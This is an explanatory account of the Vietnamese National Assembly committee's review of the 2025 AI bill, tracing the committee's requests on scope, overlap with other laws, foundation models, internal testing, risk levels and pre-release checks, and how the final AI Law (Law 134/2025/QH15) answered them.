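# The Vietnamese National Assembly committee's review of the 2025 AI bill

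## How the committee reviewed the bill

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence on 10 December 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology, under its minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, had written the bill, and the government sent it to the assembly on 7 November. The assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, chaired by Nguyễn Thanh Hải, had to review the bill before deputies debated it. The committee backed the bill but asked for many changes to its scope, its fit with other laws, its checks on AI systems before release, its liability rules and its list of banned uses. The final text, the National Assembly's *Luật 134/2025/QH15* (2025) (the AI Law), has 35 articles and took effect on 1 March 2026.

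This account of the committee's findings is based on the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology (VJST) and press reports of what Nguyễn Thanh Hải read out to the assembly, rather than on the full text of the committee's report. VJST belongs to the ministry whose bill the committee was reviewing, so it is not a fully independent source. Still, it printed plenty of the criticism, and the newspapers agree with it on the main points.

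### What verification is

Vietnam's lawmaking statute, the *Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents* (2025), sets the rules for this review, called *thẩm tra* (verification) in Vietnamese. Under Article 37, the committee responsible for a bill's field holds a plenary meeting on it and writes a report. The committee has to consider what and whom the bill covers, which points remain in dispute, and whether the bill follows Communist Party policy and is consistent with the constitution, other laws and treaties. It must assess whether the provisions are feasible and whether the state has the money and staff for the bill. The review also covers administrative procedures, gender equality, ethnic policy and the quality of the drafting.

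The report must give the committee's own view on each of these matters and record the views of individual members and other participating bodies. This is probably why published summaries, such as VJST's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), set "some opinions" beside the committee's recommendations. Those opinions are views that individual members argued, and the ministry had less reason to act on them than on the recommendations.

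The committee only advises and cannot amend or block a bill. If it thinks a bill is not ready, it reports this to the Standing Committee, the permanent body that runs the assembly's business, which may then send the papers back. The agency that submitted the bill does all the rewriting, and the reviewing committee's leadership tells the Standing Committee what it thinks of the revisions. The full assembly votes on the bill.

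Before the committee verifies a bill, the government carries out its own check, called appraisal (*thẩm định*). The Ministry of Justice, with other ministries, has up to 30 days to examine a draft before the government decides whether to submit it. Both checks cover the constitution, treaties, Party policy and drafting technique, but only the committee's list includes scope, feasibility and unresolved disagreements. Much of what the committee asked of the AI bill concerned scope and feasibility. English-language sources often confuse the two checks. VJST calls the committee's verification report an "Appraisal Report", while Anh Huy's article in the newspaper Lao Động, *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*, calls it a report on the "Inspection" of the bill.

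### The bill in outline

The bill that reached the committee had eight chapters and 36 articles. The ministry described it as a framework law, which sets principles and leaves the details to government decrees. It sorted AI systems into four levels of risk (low, medium, high and unacceptable) and banned the unacceptable ones. Providers, meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into use under their own name, had to classify their systems before release and were responsible for the classification. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported that they also had to notify the ministry of any medium- or high-risk system. The ministry that wrote the bill would therefore also be its main regulator. Fines could reach 2 billion dong (about $75,800) for an organisation, or 2% of its previous year's revenue for serious violations. The bill did not cover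 defence, security, intelligence or cryptography, according to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would replace the AI provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the assembly had passed earlier the same year.

### A compressed calendar

The ministry was still redrafting the bill quickly in October. VIBonline, a website that gathers business comments on draft laws, carried several versions, including *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo v2.0* (2025), dated 6 October, and *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo v5.0* (2025), dated 10 October. On 18 October, the Ministry of Justice issued its 22-page appraisal, which the assembly's library lists as *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). The government formally submitted the bill on 7 November with its 19-page *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025).

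By then the assembly's session, which ran from 20 October to 12 December, had been under way for almost three weeks. The statute on law-making counts most of its deadlines back from the opening day, so the opening date shows how far the AI bill departed from the ordinary calendar.

| Date (2025) | Step | Document | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Ministry of Justice appraisal | 497/BCTĐ-BTP | Within 30 days of receiving the full dossier |
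| 7 November | Government submits the bill | 1039/TTr-CP | Dossier to the committee 45 days before the session (5 September) |
| 17 November | Committee issues its report | 4439/UBKHCNMT15, as VJST's translation prints it | Report to the Standing Committee 7 days before its meeting |
| 17 November | Standing Committee discusses the bill | None reported | Ready bills go on the session's agenda 20 days before it opens (30 September) |
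| 21 November | Minister and chairwoman address the full assembly | None reported | Dossier and report to deputies 15 days before the session (5 October) |
| 27 November | Deputies debate the bill | None reported | None |
| 10 December | Vote | Law No. 134/2025/QH15 | Final text to the assembly 3 days before the vote |

Under the ordinary schedule, the committee would have received the bill a month before the ministry produced version 2.0. Instead it had ten days, and it dated its report the same day the Standing Committee met to discuss the bill. The assembly amended several articles of the law-making statute in mid-2025, so some of these deadlines may have shifted. Reporters covering the bill did not explain on what basis it skipped the deadlines. Lê Minh Hoan, the assembly's vice chairman in charge of the item, spoke only of a "limited timeframe".

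The AI bill was one of many in that session. The assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, later told voters that the session had passed 51 laws, VietnamPlus reported. Together with eight resolutions of general legal force, they made up nearly 30% of all the laws and such resolutions the assembly had adopted during its term.

### The committee's verdict

Nguyễn Thanh Hải told the Standing Committee that her committee had based its review on the draft documents, survey results and feedback from its own plenary meeting. The committee found the bill generally consistent with the constitution and the rest of the legal system, and agreed that it should be a framework law. Four days later, she told the full assembly that the committee endorsed the bill's "major policies", in VietNamNet's translation. Anh Huy reported her view that most of the provisions suited the early stage of AI development in Vietnam.

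The committee's most general objection was to the word "balance," which the ministry had used to describe how the bill would both manage and promote AI. The committee thought the word unclear and not quite right, since it implies that more of one means less of the other. It argued that sustained development depends on transparent and effective management, and asked the ministry to write "harmonize" instead. The committee went on to describe something very like a trade-off, in which rules that are too strict hold back competitiveness and rules that are too loose let risks get out of control. But it called the point about wording fundamental to how the bill's provisions were designed, and its later request to move checks from before release to after release follows the same reasoning.

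Article 37 also required the report to state whether the bill was fit to go forward. The press summaries do not quote that finding, but it was presumably yes, since the bill did go forward. Once the committee had let the bill through, it had little leverage, because declaring a bill unready is the only strong action a reviewing committee can take. Its requests then depended on the ministry's willingness to act on them and the Standing Committee's willingness to insist.

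### The Standing Committee's session

The Standing Committee took up the bill on Monday 17 November. Trần Thanh Mẫn set out four aims for the law: innovation, human rights, management by level of risk, and international cooperation combined with national control of data. He told the ministry to make sure the bill was workable and did not overlap with laws for particular sectors, which was also one of the committee's main requests. He said Vietnam should "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go". Vice chairman Trần Quang Phương wanted the bill to spell out the government's coordinating role and the ministries' management roles, according to Viet Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also worried about how overuse of AI tools might affect children's thinking.

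Trần Thanh Mẫn said at the same meeting that he expected the assembly to adopt the law before the session ended. The Standing Committee could have postponed the bill, since the law-making statute allows this when a bill has important and complicated contents that need more time. Lê Minh Hoan described the bill as new, complex and technical, but concluded that it should go to deputies at once.

His instructions divided the work much as the statute does. The government was to have the ministry study and "fully incorporate" the opinions of the Standing Committee, the Ethnic Council (the assembly's body for ethnic minority affairs) and the other committees. The ministry would be fully responsible for the quality of the revised text. Nguyễn Thanh Hải's committee would keep leading the review, together with the Ethnic Council and other committees, and report to the assembly before the session closed.

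### The reading and the debate

On the morning of 21 November the minister presented the bill to the full assembly and Nguyễn Thanh Hải read the verification report. It is unclear whether she read the document of 17 November or a revised one. VJST gave a number for the report only in its article on the Standing Committee's meeting. Its article on the plenary covers requests missing from the earlier article, such as those on AI in research and on social effects. *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh Gia, 2025), the fullest English account of the speech, adds still more. The extra requests may have been in the report all along, since reporters choose what to cover. The parts that the accounts share are nearly identical, including the complaint about "balance". The committee most likely presented substantially the same report twice, as the statute provides.

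The repeated complaint also suggests that the ministry had changed little in the four days between the meetings, and the bill still had 36 articles. The ministry did rewrite the text at some point, since the assembly's library holds a first and a second draft among the session's papers, under the title *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025). The catalogue gives only the year for each draft.

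Deputies debated the bill on 27 November, along with an investment law and a law against wasteful spending. Many of them wanted further changes to the AI bill. *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (Nam Anh, 2025) lists the subjects that needed clarifying as the planned AI fund, a National Committee on AI, the protection of vulnerable groups, jobs and school curricula. Lê Minh Hoan again told the government to study what deputies had said. The vote was 13 days away, and the statute gives deputies three days with the finished text, so the ministry had 10 days left, enough for one serious round of revision.

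### The ministry's answer and the vote

After a debate, the submitting agency has to write a report on which comments it accepted and why it declined the others. State Bank of Vietnam's *Quốc hội thông qua Luật Bảo hiểm Tiền gửi (sửa đổi)* describes one such report from the same session, No. 1118 of 1 December, in which the government answered both the deputies and the reviewing committee on a deposit insurance law. The central bank's governor read a summary to the assembly before the vote. For the AI bill, the public record of the ministry's answer is the minister's speech of 10 December. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) called the speech a report "examining" the bill, but at that point in the procedure it was almost certainly the summary of the ministry's responses.

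Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng told deputies there was broad agreement that the law was urgent. He said the ministry had based its safeguards for high-risk systems on European and South Korean models, and its measures to promote AI on an approach closer to Japan's. He pointed to a development fund, vouchers for start-ups, and supervised trials in which companies could be exempted from some or all of the rules. Outside assessment would apply only to high-risk systems on a list that the prime minister approves and can update without going back to the assembly.

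The ministry had also dropped the idea of an independent National AI Committee. The government would handle oversight, with the ministry as lead coordinator. It is not clear who had objected to the committee. Nam Anh reported that deputies wanted the provisions on such a body clarified, but did not name them. Trần Quang Phương's remarks on 17 November point towards government-led oversight, but nobody reported that he opposed a separate committee. The idea does not appear in any account of Nguyễn Thanh Hải's report. The change looks more like a response to the floor debate, or to discussions within the government, than to the verification.

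The assembly then passed the law with 429 votes in favour out of 434 cast, which Viet Nam News gave as 90.7%. Vietnamese reports calculate these percentages from the assembly's whole membership rather than the votes cast. For example, Viet Nam News' *National Assembly passes 13 key laws and resolutions on final day* (2025) gave 435 votes out of 438 as 91% "of total NA members", and Đại biểu Nhân dân, the assembly's newspaper, gave 432 out of 434 as 90.38% "of the total". The AI Law figures are consistent with an assembly of 473 members in December, as are those for two other laws passed that day, on intellectual property (432 votes, 91.33%) and high technology (437 votes, 92.39%). If so, 39 members did not take part in the vote on the AI Law, and five took part without voting in favour.

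## What the law should cover and how it fits with other laws

The committee wanted the law to cover more activities and more kinds of company, and to set clearer boundaries with about a dozen other laws. In the reported speeches, the minister directly answered only the request about overlap with the Law on Digital Technology Industry. For the other requests, the best evidence of the ministry's response is how the wording of the AI Law differs from the October drafts. Press summaries of the November bill, which came between the drafts and the law, are too brief to show when each change was made, so some changes may predate the committee's report.

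### "Harmonize" or "balance"

The committee objected to the word "balance" in the ministry's statement of the policy behind the bill. Ninh Gia reported that the committee did not want people to read the policy as a merely mechanical balance. The committee thought some duties serve both management and promotion. For example, a hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if it trusts the checks on that system.

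The ministry may have agreed within days to drop the word "balance". VJST's report of the 17 November meeting has the minister describing measures to "balance" management with promotion. Its report of his 21 November speech uses "harmonize" in the same sentence, but keeps "balancing" in the headline and opening lines. Both reports are translations, and the committee repeated its complaint on the morning of the speech, so the different wording is weak evidence of a deliberate change.

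The word did not change any duty. The final text, the National Assembly's (Quốc hội) *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), uses neither term for the relation between management and promotion. The closest provision, in Article 5, commits the state to management measures in proportion to risk and to encouraging voluntary compliance.

The ministry's earlier draft of 10 October, printed under the assembly's name (Quốc hội, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025), included a stronger principle, that the state would impose mandatory rules only on systems with a clear risk of harm. A company could have cited that principle against a burdensome decree. The AI Law omits it, and the omission probably matters more to companies than the choice between "balance" and "harmonize". No account of the committee's report mentions the principle.

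### A framework law and the sector laws

The committee accepted the ministry's choice of a framework law but recorded some opinions that raised problems with it. One was that AI is changing so fast that the assembly might soon have to amend even a framework law. Another was that the AI Law should be a foundation, with a chapter on AI in each specialised law. According to Ninh Gia's account, the committee itself argued that the law could not "stand alone" because AI had spread so widely, from transport and medicine to finance and journalism. The sector provisions would set out who manages AI in each field, what safety standards apply and what obligations the parties have to each other.

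The minister had called the bill both a "framework law" and a "foundational law", so the disagreement was mostly about who should write the sector rules. A committee must verify a chapter in the health law before the assembly votes on it. The government can issue a decree without the assembly, and a ministry can issue a circular by itself.

The AI Law takes the quicker route. Article 6 requires stricter risk management in essential fields that directly affect life, health, rights or public order, and sets specific requirements for health care and education. In health care, AI must be safe for patients, work reliably in real conditions and protect health data. In education, it must suit learners' age and development, guard against risks in grading and sorting them, and protect their data. The article sets no specific requirements for transport, the media or finance, which the committee had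 also mentioned. The government and the ministries write the detailed requirements for their own sectors.

Article 6 sets out aims more than standards, so a hospital cannot tell from it how reliable a diagnostic system has to be. Anh Huy reported that the committee wanted the framework provisions to be clear, concise and principled enough to guide the documents that would follow, but the law gives the ministries only a little guidance on sector rules.

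The final text makes early amendment look less likely than forecast. Eighteen of the law's 35 articles direct the government to supply details, including the criteria for classifying risk and the rules on reporting incidents. The government can therefore revise many of the parts most likely to become outdated without going back to the assembly. It cannot revise the definitions, the list of banned acts or the basic rules on liability in this way. A decree or circular also cannot override an existing statute, so if a provision of the health or transport law conflicts with an AI rule, the assembly will still have to amend that law. The members who wanted a chapter in each sector's law may get some of what they asked for through such amendments.

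### Overlap with other laws

The committee named different laws at different meetings. On 17 November it asked the ministry to check the bill against the Civil Code, the Law on Product and Goods Quality, and the Law on Standards and Technical Regulations. It also wanted clarity on how the bill relates to the sector laws and, on copyright in AI-generated works, to the draft intellectual property law. At the plenary four days later, VJST reported, the committee called the bill's scope quite broad. It asked for clearer boundaries with the Data Law, the Law on Digital Technology Industry, and the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation. Ninh Gia's list also includes the laws on network information security and digital transformation.

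The minister answered that the bill would take over the AI provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry and abolish the originals. Article 33 of the AI Law does this by repealing all of that law's Chapter IV and four provisions in Articles 3, 4, 12 and 34. The AI Law repeals nothing else, and it either refers to other laws or does not mention them.

| Law the committee named | How the AI Law deals with it |
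|---|---|
| Digital Technology Industry | Repeals its AI provisions (Article 33), but still relies on it for business incentives (Article 20) |
| Science, Technology and Innovation | Leaves supervised trials to it, with some added rules (Article 21) |
| Data | Bans the use of data in breach of it (Article 7) and applies it to databases for AI (Article 17) |
| Civil Code | Leaves compensation to civil law, with special rules for high-risk systems (Article 29) |
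| Standards and Technical Regulations | Adds an assessment under it wherever AI standards exist (Article 13) |
| Product and Goods Quality | Does not mention it |
| Intellectual Property | Bans the use of data in breach of it (Article 7), with no rule on copyright in AI-generated works |

When a law cross-references another instead of repealing the overlapping provisions, both remain in force and companies must obey both. Article 13 is the clearest case. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment under the AI Law and, if technical standards for AI exist, must also undergo the assessment required by the standards law. The government could align the two assessments by decree, but the statute does not merge them.

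The committee also raised the place of AI in school and university curricula. The AI Law addresses this directly in Article 23, which puts basic AI content into the compulsory school curriculum and encourages universities and vocational colleges to build their own programmes.

The October drafts contained two provisions for handling overlap that the AI Law lacks. One was a rule for conflicts, which was already in the version of 6 October, also titled Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). If the AI law and another law both regulated the same AI matter, the AI law would prevail unless the other law expressly disapplied it. A later sector law could set a different rule only by specifying which part of the AI law it was setting aside. Without such a clause, Vietnam's general rule presumably applies, and the later of two statutes prevails. A future transport law could then displace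 part of the AI Law without mentioning it. The general rule also does little to resolve conflicts with the intellectual property law, because the assembly passed it on the same day as the AI Law.

The other device, in the 10 October draft, would have let a company whose system came under the AI law, the Data Law and the Personal Data Protection Law file one consolidated impact assessment instead of separate reports. This would have been a more concrete way to deal with the sort of duplication the committee was worried about than a clearer boundary in the text. It isn't known whether either device was still in the bill that the committee reviewed. If so, the final text moved away from the committee's request; otherwise, the ministry did not bring them back.

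The committee found the bill broadly compatible with treaties but asked the ministry to take account of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. Countries had signed that treaty, which deals with computer crime and the sharing of electronic evidence, in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October, less than two weeks before the government submitted the bill. The AI Law does not name the convention. Article 32 refers generally to treaties to which Vietnam is a party, but only for international cooperation, and signing a treaty does not by itself make a country a party. The 10 October draft had required all AI activity to comply with Vietnam's treaties, but the matching principle in the AI Law covers only the constitution and the law.

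### Intermediaries and foundation models

The committee wanted the law to have firmer boundaries to prevent overlap, but also to cover more of the businesses involved in AI. *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025), a report by the state news agency VNA, reports that the committee asked for provisions on "intermediary entities" so that the state could manage the whole AI value chain. The committee was particularly concerned about risk from companies that supply platforms and foundation models (large, general models that other companies adapt for their own products).

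The ministry had already written much of this and then cut part of it. The 6 October draft defined an importer as someone based in Vietnam who brings a foreign-branded AI system onto the Vietnamese market, and made the importer responsible for checking that the system conformed before distribution. It defined a distributor as anyone else in the supply chain who sold, leased or gave access to a system or model. The ministry removed both definitions from the 10 October draft. The removal looks hasty, since Article 11 still required "the provider or importer" to classify the system.

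Both drafts also defined general-purpose AI models as models that can do many kinds of tasks and serve as a base for other systems. They defined "systemic risk" as the risk that such a model's most powerful capabilities could spread harm widely along the value chain or across borders.

Article 3 of the AI Law instead defines developers, providers, deployers, users and affected persons. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system and directly controls its methods, training data or parameters. This plainly includes a company that makes a foundation model, but developers as such have few duties. They must keep systems safe, and after a serious incident they must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Providers and deployers are responsible for classification, conformity assessment and labelling.

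A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both a provider and a developer, with the duties of both. If it only licenses the underlying model to a Vietnamese firm, which builds a product and sells it under its own brand, the Vietnamese firm is the provider and has to classify the product. That firm may know little about how the model was trained, and the law does not expressly require the foundation-model company to tell it before release. Elsewhere, the AI Law mentions general-purpose and foundation models only as things for the state to build, fund or support (Articles 16, 18 and 25).

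The law also covers intermediaries only partially. A reseller that puts its own brand on someone else's system is a provider, because the definition applies regardless of who developed the system. A shop that sells the same system under the maker's brand probably has no role under the law. An online platform that runs the system for its customers is harder to classify, but it could count as a deployer if it controls the system and uses it to provide a service. Providers of foreign high-risk systems must keep a legal contact point in Vietnam, which performs some of the functions the importer would have performed.

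The AI Law's territorial wording is also narrower than that of the earlier drafts. The 6 October draft covered foreign organisations whose AI activity affected users or the market in Vietnam, wherever the activity took place. According to VJST, the November bill covered those "supplying AI outcomes used in Vietnam". Article 2 of the AI Law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activity in Vietnam. Regulators may well read that to include selling an online service to Vietnamese customers, but they would not have had to argue the point under the earlier texts. The committee got little of what it wanted from this group of requests.

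### Testing inside a company

The committee had more success with research and testing done entirely in-house. Suppose a power company builds an AI system to control switching on its own network, has its own staff train and test it, and never offers it to anyone else. A mistake could cut power to a hospital or injure a repair worker, so the system would very likely count as high-risk, a category that covers systems that can do significant damage to life or health.

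Under the 6 October draft, internal training, research, development and testing fell outside the law as long as the company did not aim, at that stage, to market the product or release it widely to the public. A power company testing an AI system would have been exempt however dangerous its tests were. The 10 October draft exempted work only if it was entirely internal and did not affect users, third parties or the outside environment. The power company's tests on a simulator would still have been exempt, but tests on its live network would have lost the exemption if they affected customers. The weakness of this rule is that a company might not know whether its tests were exempt until something went wrong, when it was too late for precautions.

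The committee objected that high-risk systems can cause serious technical incidents or cybersecurity problems even when a company uses them only internally. It asked for rules on training, research, development and internal testing. This suggests that the November bill either still excluded these activities or had no useful rules on them.

The AI Law covers research and development as well as provision, deployment and use. Article 1 excludes only activity that serves defence, security or cryptography alone, not internal work, so the law covers the power company's tests from the start. But the main precautionary duties are to classify the system, notify the ministry and complete the conformity assessment. A provider must do these before putting the system into use, so they are not yet due while it is still testing the system.

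Some duties apply during testing. The company cannot train or test on data it obtained unlawfully. As a developer, it must keep the system safe and secure and promptly find and fix faults that could cause harm. If the system trips part of the live network, that probably counts as a serious incident, because the definition covers events that cause or threaten significant harm and does not require the system to be on the market. The company would then have to act at once and notify the authorities. Inspectors could ask for its technical files, logs and training data.

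Once the company starts relying on the system to run the network, the remaining duties apply, though the wording fits in-house tools poorly. The company is clearly a deployer, but it is a provider only if it puts the system into use under its own "name, brand or trademark", and an internal control program may have no brand. The sensible reading is that the company puts the system into use in its own name and so has both roles. On a stricter reading, nobody would have to classify the system, since deployers normally inherit the provider's classification. The October drafts included a statement that one organisation could hold several roles and owe the duties of each, but the AI Law omits it.

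A bigger uncertainty is when testing ends, because the law does not define "putting into use". A company could run a system on its live network for months and call it a trial. Article 7 bans using research or testing as a cover for unlawful acts, which should catch deliberate attempts to avoid classification, but it doesn't settle borderline cases where a company acts in good faith. The government could settle them in its decree on classification and notification. Until it does, the law covers internal testing, as the committee wanted, but provides little control over it in advance.

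### AI in scientific research

The committee also asked for a separate section on using AI in training, research and innovation, which it said the bill lacked. It made this request more because of AI's potential benefits than its dangers. Nguyễn Thanh Hải gave the examples of AI that helps design proteins and discover materials unknown to humans, and argued that such work could produce results beyond the reach of traditional methods.

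The AI Law has two clauses on AI in scientific research but no separate section on it. Article 6(3) requires anyone using AI in scientific research to uphold research ethics and scientific integrity and to prevent fraud and plagiarism. Article 18(4) commits the state to promoting AI for scientific analysis and simulation, for designing and testing technology, and for automating research. This clause is closer to what the committee had in mind, but it creates no programme or entitlement. The government has to work out the measures, and the new AI development fund may pay for some of them.

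The 10 October draft did not apply to AI systems and models developed or used for research, training and scientific development, and its definition of a deployer excluded basic scientific research. The AI Law has neither exception. A university laboratory that uses a protein-design system in its professional work is probably a deployer, and one that builds such a system must classify it before releasing it under its own name. Many research tools will probably count as low-risk, so their makers would not have to notify the ministry.

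## Risk levels, checks before release and readiness

How much a company must do before releasing an AI system in Vietnam depends on the system's risk level, which the company chooses itself. The committee seems not to have objected to this approach, but it did object to the paperwork the bill required before release, and wanted the state to rely more on inspecting systems already in use. The AI Law cut some of the paperwork, but a new high-risk system must still pass an assessment before it goes into use.

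### From four levels to three

The ministry's draft of 10 October, which carries the National Assembly's name, defined four risk levels. A system was unacceptable if it could do serious and irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, or if someone used it for acts the law forbids. It was high-risk if it could do significant harm to life, health, legal rights or important public interests. It was medium-risk if it could deceive, confuse or manipulate people who did not realise they were dealing with AI or AI-made content. All other systems were low-risk. VietNamNet reported that the minister presented the same four levels to the assembly on 21 November.

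Little is on record about the committee's view of the risk levels. Ninh Gia reports that the committee asked for supervision "based on risk management", which suggests it accepted the general idea, but neither that account nor Anh Huy's mentions any comment on the number of levels or their criteria. Trần Thanh Mẫn's call in the Standing Committee for management by level of risk was just as general.

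Article 9 of the AI Law keeps only three risk levels (high, medium and low), and Article 7 prohibits the uses once classed as unacceptable. Article 9 bases classification on three criteria: the effect on human rights, safety and security; the field of use, especially if it is essential; and the number of users and scale of impact. It sets no thresholds and leaves the details to the government.

The ministry must have dropped the fourth level in the 19 days between the minister's speech and the vote, but it isn't clear who asked for this. The committee may have prompted the change by asking for a longer list of prohibited acts that also covered what users do with AI, since a list of people's conduct fits badly into a scale for rating AI systems. The change may also have come from the floor debate or the ministry's own redrafting.

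The new arrangement is clearer. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins points out that the three levels now apply only to otherwise lawful systems, which makes classification less ambiguous than under the European Union's AI Act. Under the old scale, providers were unlikely to classify their own products as unacceptable. The scale was also easy to misread. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* described the systems facing a ban as "high-risk", the bill's name for a level it permitted.

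The change also affects which systems are legal. The October definition of an unacceptable system depended partly on what the system could do, whereas Article 7 mostly bans building or using systems for particular purposes. Suppose a company makes a voice-cloning tool good enough to imitate a general giving orders. Under the October definition, regulators could have called the tool unacceptable whatever the company intended. Under the AI Law, the tool is legal unless someone develops or uses it for a banned purpose. It might still count as high-risk, since that definition now includes harm to national security.

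### Classification and notice

Article 10 keeps the bill's rule that providers classify their own systems before release and notify the ministry of any medium- or high-risk one. For those systems, providers must also prepare a classification dossier and send the notice through the government's one-stop AI portal. The article does not require them to wait for approval. A deployer can rely on the provider's classification unless the deployer changes the system in a way that creates new or greater risks, in which case the two must reclassify it together.

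Providers have an incentive to choose a low risk level, and the law relies on inspections to catch those that wrongly do so. Officials check high-risk systems periodically and whenever there are signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, sample checks or independent evaluations, and look at low-risk ones after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it. If they find a mistake or a dishonest declaration, they can make the provider reclassify the system, complete its paperwork or suspend use. But a provider that passes off a high-risk system as low-risk sends no notice, so the ministry may not know the system exists until something goes wrong.

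The ministry's October draft would have let providers who were unsure of the right risk level ask for a written confirmation with legal force. The AI Law lets them ask the ministry for guidance but does not make the answer binding, which leaves them with less certainty.

The duty to notify also widened. The October draft required providers to register high-risk systems and encouraged them to register the rest. The November bill required notice for medium-risk systems too, and the AI Law kept this. The medium level probably includes many chatbots and image generators, so this duty may apply to more companies than any other pre-release duty. Neither Anh Huy nor Ninh Gia reported any objection to it from the committee, even though it is a check before release.

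### The objection to files and logs

The committee objected to the November bill's rules on technical files, which document how a system works, and activity logs, which record what it does. According to Ninh Gia, these rules were "rather detailed" and applied before a system went into operation. Anh Huy reported that the committee argued such requirements would raise compliance costs, slow innovation and the use of AI, and make the country less competitive and less attractive to investors. The committee asked the ministry to cut the list-like requirements and wanted the law to focus on technical standards, procedures for assessment and inspection, and ways of investigating problems.

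The cost argument is most convincing for small companies with fairly harmless products, which would have to write a file that nobody may ever read. It is weaker for dangerous systems. Inspectors who arrive after an accident need the file and the logs to work out what happened, and a company cannot recreate logs it never kept. Checks after release therefore depend on much the same records as checks before release. A law can require less detail in these records and stop officials from asking for them in advance, but it must still require companies to keep them.

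Inspections after release also come too late for some kinds of harm. If a diagnostic system misses tumours, patients will suffer before anyone finds the fault. The committee reasoned the same way when it asked for rules on internal testing of high-risk systems. The two requests are compatible if the committee wanted lighter checks for most systems and earlier checks for the most dangerous, but no one reported that it made this distinction.

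The October draft required every provider, whatever the risk level, to prepare and keep a technical file. For high-risk systems, providers and deployers had to keep files that included operating logs. A separate article required automatic logging and let courts and officials demand the logs after an incident or dispute.

Article 14(1)(c) of the National Assembly's final text replaces most of these rules. It applies only to providers of high-risk systems, who must keep technical files and logs to the extent necessary for the conformity assessment and for inspections after release. Officials may request only what they need for an inspection and must not expose business secrets. The rules were still detailed in November, so the ministry probably made much of this cut after the review, and it looks like a direct response to the committee.

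The protection for companies has some gaps. Article 14 lets them explain a high-risk system to the authorities without revealing source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. But under Article 28 they must hand over training data during an inspection if it is needed to establish a cause or responsibility. Article 31 requires officials to keep source code and algorithms confidential, which seems to imply that officials will sometimes receive them.

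### How far the checks moved

The table compares what a provider had to do before release under the October draft with what it has to do now.

| Risk level | Draft of 10 October | AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Classify the system and prepare a technical file | Classify the system |
| Medium | Classify the system and prepare a technical file; registration voluntary | Classify the system, prepare a classification dossier and notify the ministry |
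| High | Classify and register the system, prepare a technical file, pass a conformity assessment | Classify the system, prepare a classification dossier, notify the ministry, prepare the necessary technical records, pass a conformity assessment |

Low-risk systems clearly benefited. For medium-risk systems, the ministry replaced a technical file with a classification dossier and added compulsory notice, so the overall burden depends on how much the government requires in the dossier. For high-risk systems, the order of steps has not changed. Article 13 requires a conformity assessment before the system goes into use and again after any significant change. The assessment confirms that the system meets Article 14's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and technical records. The provider therefore still needs its technical file before release, though the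 file can contain less.

The prime minister issues a list of systems that need certification, and an outside body registered or recognised under Vietnamese law must assess those systems. For any other high-risk system, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body. Self-assessment is much closer to what the committee wanted, because no outsider has to see the work before release. It still costs money, and a provider that skips it breaks the law from the first day of use.

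The ministry had planned this division before the committee saw the bill. The October draft already offered both outside certification and self-assessment, though it called self-assessment "supervision during use" even though the provider had to complete it before release. It also stated the principle that only systems with a clear and serious risk of harm needed outside confirmation before release, while the rest would be monitored afterward. The AI Law keeps the division but omits this principle. So the committee was partly asking for what the ministry had already chosen to do, and the law's main check before release remained after the review.

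Before the vote, the minister summarized the bill as requiring outside assessment only for listed systems. That matches Article 13, but it could easily have led deputies to think that other high-risk systems would reach the market without any assessment.

A few other changes reduce the cost of the checks. The October draft did not let a supervised trial replace a certificate, but under Article 21 of the AI Law, the authorities can use trial results to recognise a system's conformity. Article 25 provides for help with assessment costs for start-ups and smaller companies, along with free template files and self-assessment tools. The October draft would have required all foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a local entity or agent. The law requires a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if their systems need certification, and otherwise just a contact point. These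 changes may help small or foreign companies more than the shorter rules on files and logs. None of these changes appears in Anh Huy's or Ninh Gia's account of what the committee requested.

### Decrees, list and portal

The committee also wanted the ministry to finish the draft decree and other guiding documents so that the government could issue them promptly and avoid legal gaps. The law took effect 81 days after the vote, which did not leave much time for this.

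Baker McKenzie (2025), an international law firm, described an October draft that would have taken effect on 1 January 2026 but postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 18 months, to the middle of 2027. The AI Law has no such delay for new systems, so their providers had to comply from 1 March 2026. Article 35 gives extra time only for systems already in operation on that date. Their providers and deployers have until 1 September 2027 to comply for systems in health, education or finance, and until 1 March 2027 for systems in any other field. These systems can keep running in the meantime unless the regulator finds a risk of serious harm. The ministry needed its decrees well over a year earlier than the October plan would have required.

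The government has since issued detailed rules for the law, according to a headline on the news aggregator Báo Mới. The headline doesn't include the main decree's number or date, so it's uncertain whether the decree was ready by 1 March.

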